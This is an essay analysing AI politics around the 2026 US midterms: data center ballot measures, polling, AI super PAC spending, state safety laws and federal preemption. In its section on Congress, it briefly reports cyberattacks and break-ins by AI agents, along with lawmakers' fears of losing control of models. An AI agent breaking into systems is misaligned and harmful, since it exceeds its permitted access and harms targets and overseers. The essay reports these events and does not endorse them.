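Data centers are the best case for testing the diversion effect, because people can oppose one without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. Public opinion about them was still forming in December 2025, when *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported a Navigator Research survey of 1,000 registered voters. In the survey, 36% would support a data center in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new data centers.

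Two or three months later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 31% strongly, and only 21% supported them. Opposition may well have grown that winter, but some of the difference between the two surveys must come from Annenberg offering a neutral answer, which 30% chose, and interviewing adult citizens whether or not they were registered to vote.

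Navigator also tested a case for building more data centers, based on jobs, growth and competition with China, against two replies. The first was that building should continue, but with technology companies paying their fair share and protections for consumers and the environment. Voters preferred this reply to the case for building by 44 points. The second was that the country should slow or stop construction, partly because data centers "make tech billionaires even richer". Voters preferred it to the case for building by only 4 points, even though it appealed more openly to resentment of the companies.

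Companies can meet the more popular demand, relief from high utility bills, by spending money. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after a campaign that, according to GZERO Media, connected high utility bills to the idea that data centers should "pay their fair share". A few months later, the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would cover the full cost of generating their data centers' power, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* noted. If companies kept to such an agreement, customers would have less reason to complain about their bills, but the companies could do so without testing any models for dangerous abilities.

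### How Ohio voted

Ohio, Denise's state, had the largest local revolt against data centers. It has more than 200 working data centers and ranks fifth among the states in data center projects. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate, made data centers a central theme of his 2026 campaign and called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more.

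On November 3, Ohio communities voted on 21 of the 41 local data center measures on ballots nationwide. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the main results. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned all data centers. Voters in Perry instead put financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks. Across all ten states, voters sided with data centers in only one contest. Brown won his race the same night.

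These votes are better evidence of what people want than any poll, because they have legal consequences. They are also clearer evidence than Brown's victory, because each measure concerned only data centers. A resident of Urbana could vote for both Husted and the ban. But the places that held votes were not a random sample of the country, because opponents are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where a developer has proposed something unpopular and where they expect to win.

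The votes also don't show that people rejected data centers because they distrusted AI companies. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) emphasizes electricity costs, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds pollution and points out that Black environmental organizers had been in this fight for years. People might object to other industrial projects, such as a smelter, for the same reasons. Still, opinion of AI plays some part. In Navigator's survey, people who viewed AI favorably supported a local data center by 52% to 21%, a much wider margin than among voters as a whole.

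### What safety groups gained from the revolt

Local bans on data centers could slow the AI industry, which risk-focused advocates have struggled to do by other means. Companies need data centers to train larger models, so town councils might delay advanced AI even if their reasons have nothing to do with its dangers. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity.

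But that delay would be unreliable. A developer that loses in Sunbury can try another county or country, and a ban on buildings doesn't affect models that companies have already trained. It also doesn't require anyone to use the extra time for safety research.

Safety groups tried to benefit from the public mood. In the weeks before the election, they released new analysis and ads almost daily to persuade politicians that AI would influence how people voted. Industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. Public First would have found it awkward to join the revolt fully because its network supports candidates of both parties and depends heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic needs computing power as much as its rivals do, so it has little reason to pay for a campaign against data centers.

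Some candidates combined the causes on their own. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, joined Senator Bernie Sanders in calling for regulation and public ownership of AI, and The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* praised his plan for going further than Sanders's. El-Sayed won his Senate race. Safety advocates may get stricter laws from politicians like him, but those laws would be tied to public ownership, which few Republicans could vote for.

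### Who paid for the campaigns

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each.

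Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave $20 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Smaller groups joined in on both sides, including Innovation Council Action, which *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (ABC News, 2026) linked to two of Trump's advisers.

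The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and by Sledge's count they spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety bill, was running for a safe Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future kept one of its best-known opponents out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised voters action on it.

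Spending fell after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups were retreating because they had discovered how unpopular AI was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how industry super PACs give modest sums to near-certain winners, which earns them goodwill and improves their record of success. They might do this even if AI were popular. But Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped to fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

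### How the candidates did

Leading the Future's one large bet on a competitive general election failed. It spent $4.8 million, or $4.1 million by White's count, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. These are the contests in which AI groups' spending is easiest to compare with the result:

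| Contest | AI groups' spending | Winner in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
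| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican |

Alliance for a Better Future, which White calls a conservative AI group, also lost in Kansas. Its ad there promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI for their own benefit. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

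The results in the table appear more modest than Hashim's (2026) claim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that safety groups "won big". Public First was on the winning side in Colorado and Nebraska and on the losing side in Alabama, and it had already lost its most expensive contest, in New York. A candidate's party predicts these results better than the candidate's sponsor does. Stan likewise notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them.

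White's larger totals also need careful interpretation. In the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, AI and cryptocurrency groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to defeat Brown in Ohio. Its failure is good evidence of the limits of campaign money but very weak evidence about AI.

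### Whether AI decided any contests

Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to their 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for corporate clients. Hashim judges that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) says that anger over data centers contributed to the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes those victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

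These accounts are compatible if AI added a little to a victory that Democrats would have won anyway. Under 1% of voters ranked AI as their top issue, so it is unlikely to explain a nationwide shift large enough to give Democrats Senate seats in Kansas and Texas.

Resentment of the rich is another possible explanation for the industry's losses. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Voters who rejected those candidates may have rejected Leading the Future's candidate for the same reason, whatever they thought of AI. But this resentment had limits, since a wealth tax in California was trailing in early counts.

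Even with better data, comparing Democrats who advertised against data centers with Democrats in similar districts who didn't would give only limited evidence of whether the ads worked. Campaigns choose their messages after polling their own voters, so the advertisers would mostly have been running where people already disliked data centers. The same ads also attacked tax breaks, billionaires and high bills, so even a clear advantage wouldn't show which attack had worked.

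### Little confidence in either party

Neither party entered the election with the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC Center's September 2026 poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling the issue. Navigator had asked a similar question nine months earlier, and 23% chose the Democrats and 25% the Republicans. Almost a year of Democratic attacks on data centers had apparently not convinced people that Democrats would do a better job.

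Annenberg found that AI divided the parties less than other issues did. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was large, but it was the narrowest of the eight. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%.

Voters who distrust both parties may become resigned, but neither party can take them for granted. A politician who wants a safety law has some chance of finding allies in the other party, as long as the issue doesn't become another test of party loyalty. The 2026 campaign made such a test more likely, because Democrats attacked Republicans over data centers far more than the reverse.

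### Two state laws on severe risk

States acted on catastrophic risk before Congress did. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which applies mainly to the largest developers of advanced AI. They must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report dangers, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside testing or let officials block a release. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have allowed the state to sue them.

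Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which makes it harder to attribute the law to distrust of companies. Legislators could have voted for it because they thought the companies couldn't regulate themselves or because they trusted Anthropic's advice. The version that became law also leaves companies in charge of their own practices and mostly requires them to tell the public what those practices are.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul demanded changes that would make it resemble California's law. In its headline, Transformer wrote that she "guts the RAISE Act". The version she then agreed to sign gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, which is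 stricter than California's rule, but it cuts the maximum fine to $3 million.

Public opinion didn't stop Hochul from weakening the bill. That same month, 60% of voters told Navigator they wanted more AI regulation. Few of them could have known what the bill originally said, and hardly any would have chosen a governor on that basis. Hochul had more to gain from an issue voters could see, and she promised in her reelection campaign to make data centers pay more tax. That contrast fits the diversion effect quite well, although a governor might do both things even if voters weren't distracted. She could have weakened the bill because she thought strict state rules would drive AI companies away.

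### The fight over federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. AI companies generally prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. Safety advocates fear that Congress will override the state laws and put little in their place.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the order as a gift to industry lobbyists that undermined years of work by consumer advocates. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage a state from passing one.

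The public's view of preemption is hard to determine. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on AI regulation, but someone can want that and still object to a federal law that stops their state from doing more.

In Congress, the main starting point is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a stronger bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, official approval of the most powerful models and narrower limits on state law. He even considers strict liability possible, which would make developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless.

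Hashim's forecast depends on Republican votes. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives would have to join them. Hashim thinks Trump might sign instead, because he hates losing and because AI companies, expecting a Democratic president in 2028, will soften their opposition. Smith (2026) is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. She expects the mixture of state laws to survive the midterms, though she thinks a federal standard could follow.

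Any federal bill will probably require safety advocates to make a trade, such as accepting the end of state laws like SB 53 in return for national testing rules. That would be a good trade if the rules were strong and the agency enforcing them stayed independent. But a later president could neglect the rules, and by then the states might have lost the power to step in.

### What moved members of Congress

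The best evidence about lawmakers' motives concerns a different bill, and it suggests that events influenced them more than public distrust did. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. He adds that, after the summer's cyberattacks, lawmakers in both parties were worried about developers losing control of their models.

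The sources were anonymous and spoke two days after Coxon resigned. Senators seldom begin and negotiate a serious bill that quickly, so the resignation may have revived or accelerated work already under way. Still, the report is evidence against a strong version of the discounting effect. Cruz supports racing China, so he had a good excuse to dismiss an AI researcher's alarm as hype, but if the report is right, he took it seriously enough to negotiate.

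Distrust may have helped indirectly. A senator who already doubted that AI companies would restrain themselves would have found Coxon's accusations easier to believe. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents could have affected senators as they did Engagious's focus groups, by supplying proof that didn't depend on anyone's word. But no interview or voting record shows how a legislator who trusted the companies would have reacted to the same events, so nobody can say how much the distrust contributed.

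Politicians' explanations are less informative. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has a bill to promote, so claiming that voters demanded it helps her whether or not they did. Such claims can still have consequences, because if enough Democrats believe the issue of AI helped them win, they will act on that belief.

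Some of that energy may go into matters other than safety. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are collecting lawmakers' statements about what they will investigate once Democrats take control in January, in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Their categories include AI companies, chip exports, data centers, surveillance, and the industry's ties to the White House. In November, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. He was concerned with corporate wrongdoing and abuse of power. Someone who distrusts AI companies would want Congress to investigate both, but they have little to do with whether a model could escape human control.

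WilmerHale expects safety to get attention too, including how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. The firm earns money guiding companies through investigations, so it has a reason to predict many of them. It also advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may make fewer public promises about safety, and Congress would then have to legislate some of what they used to offer voluntarily.
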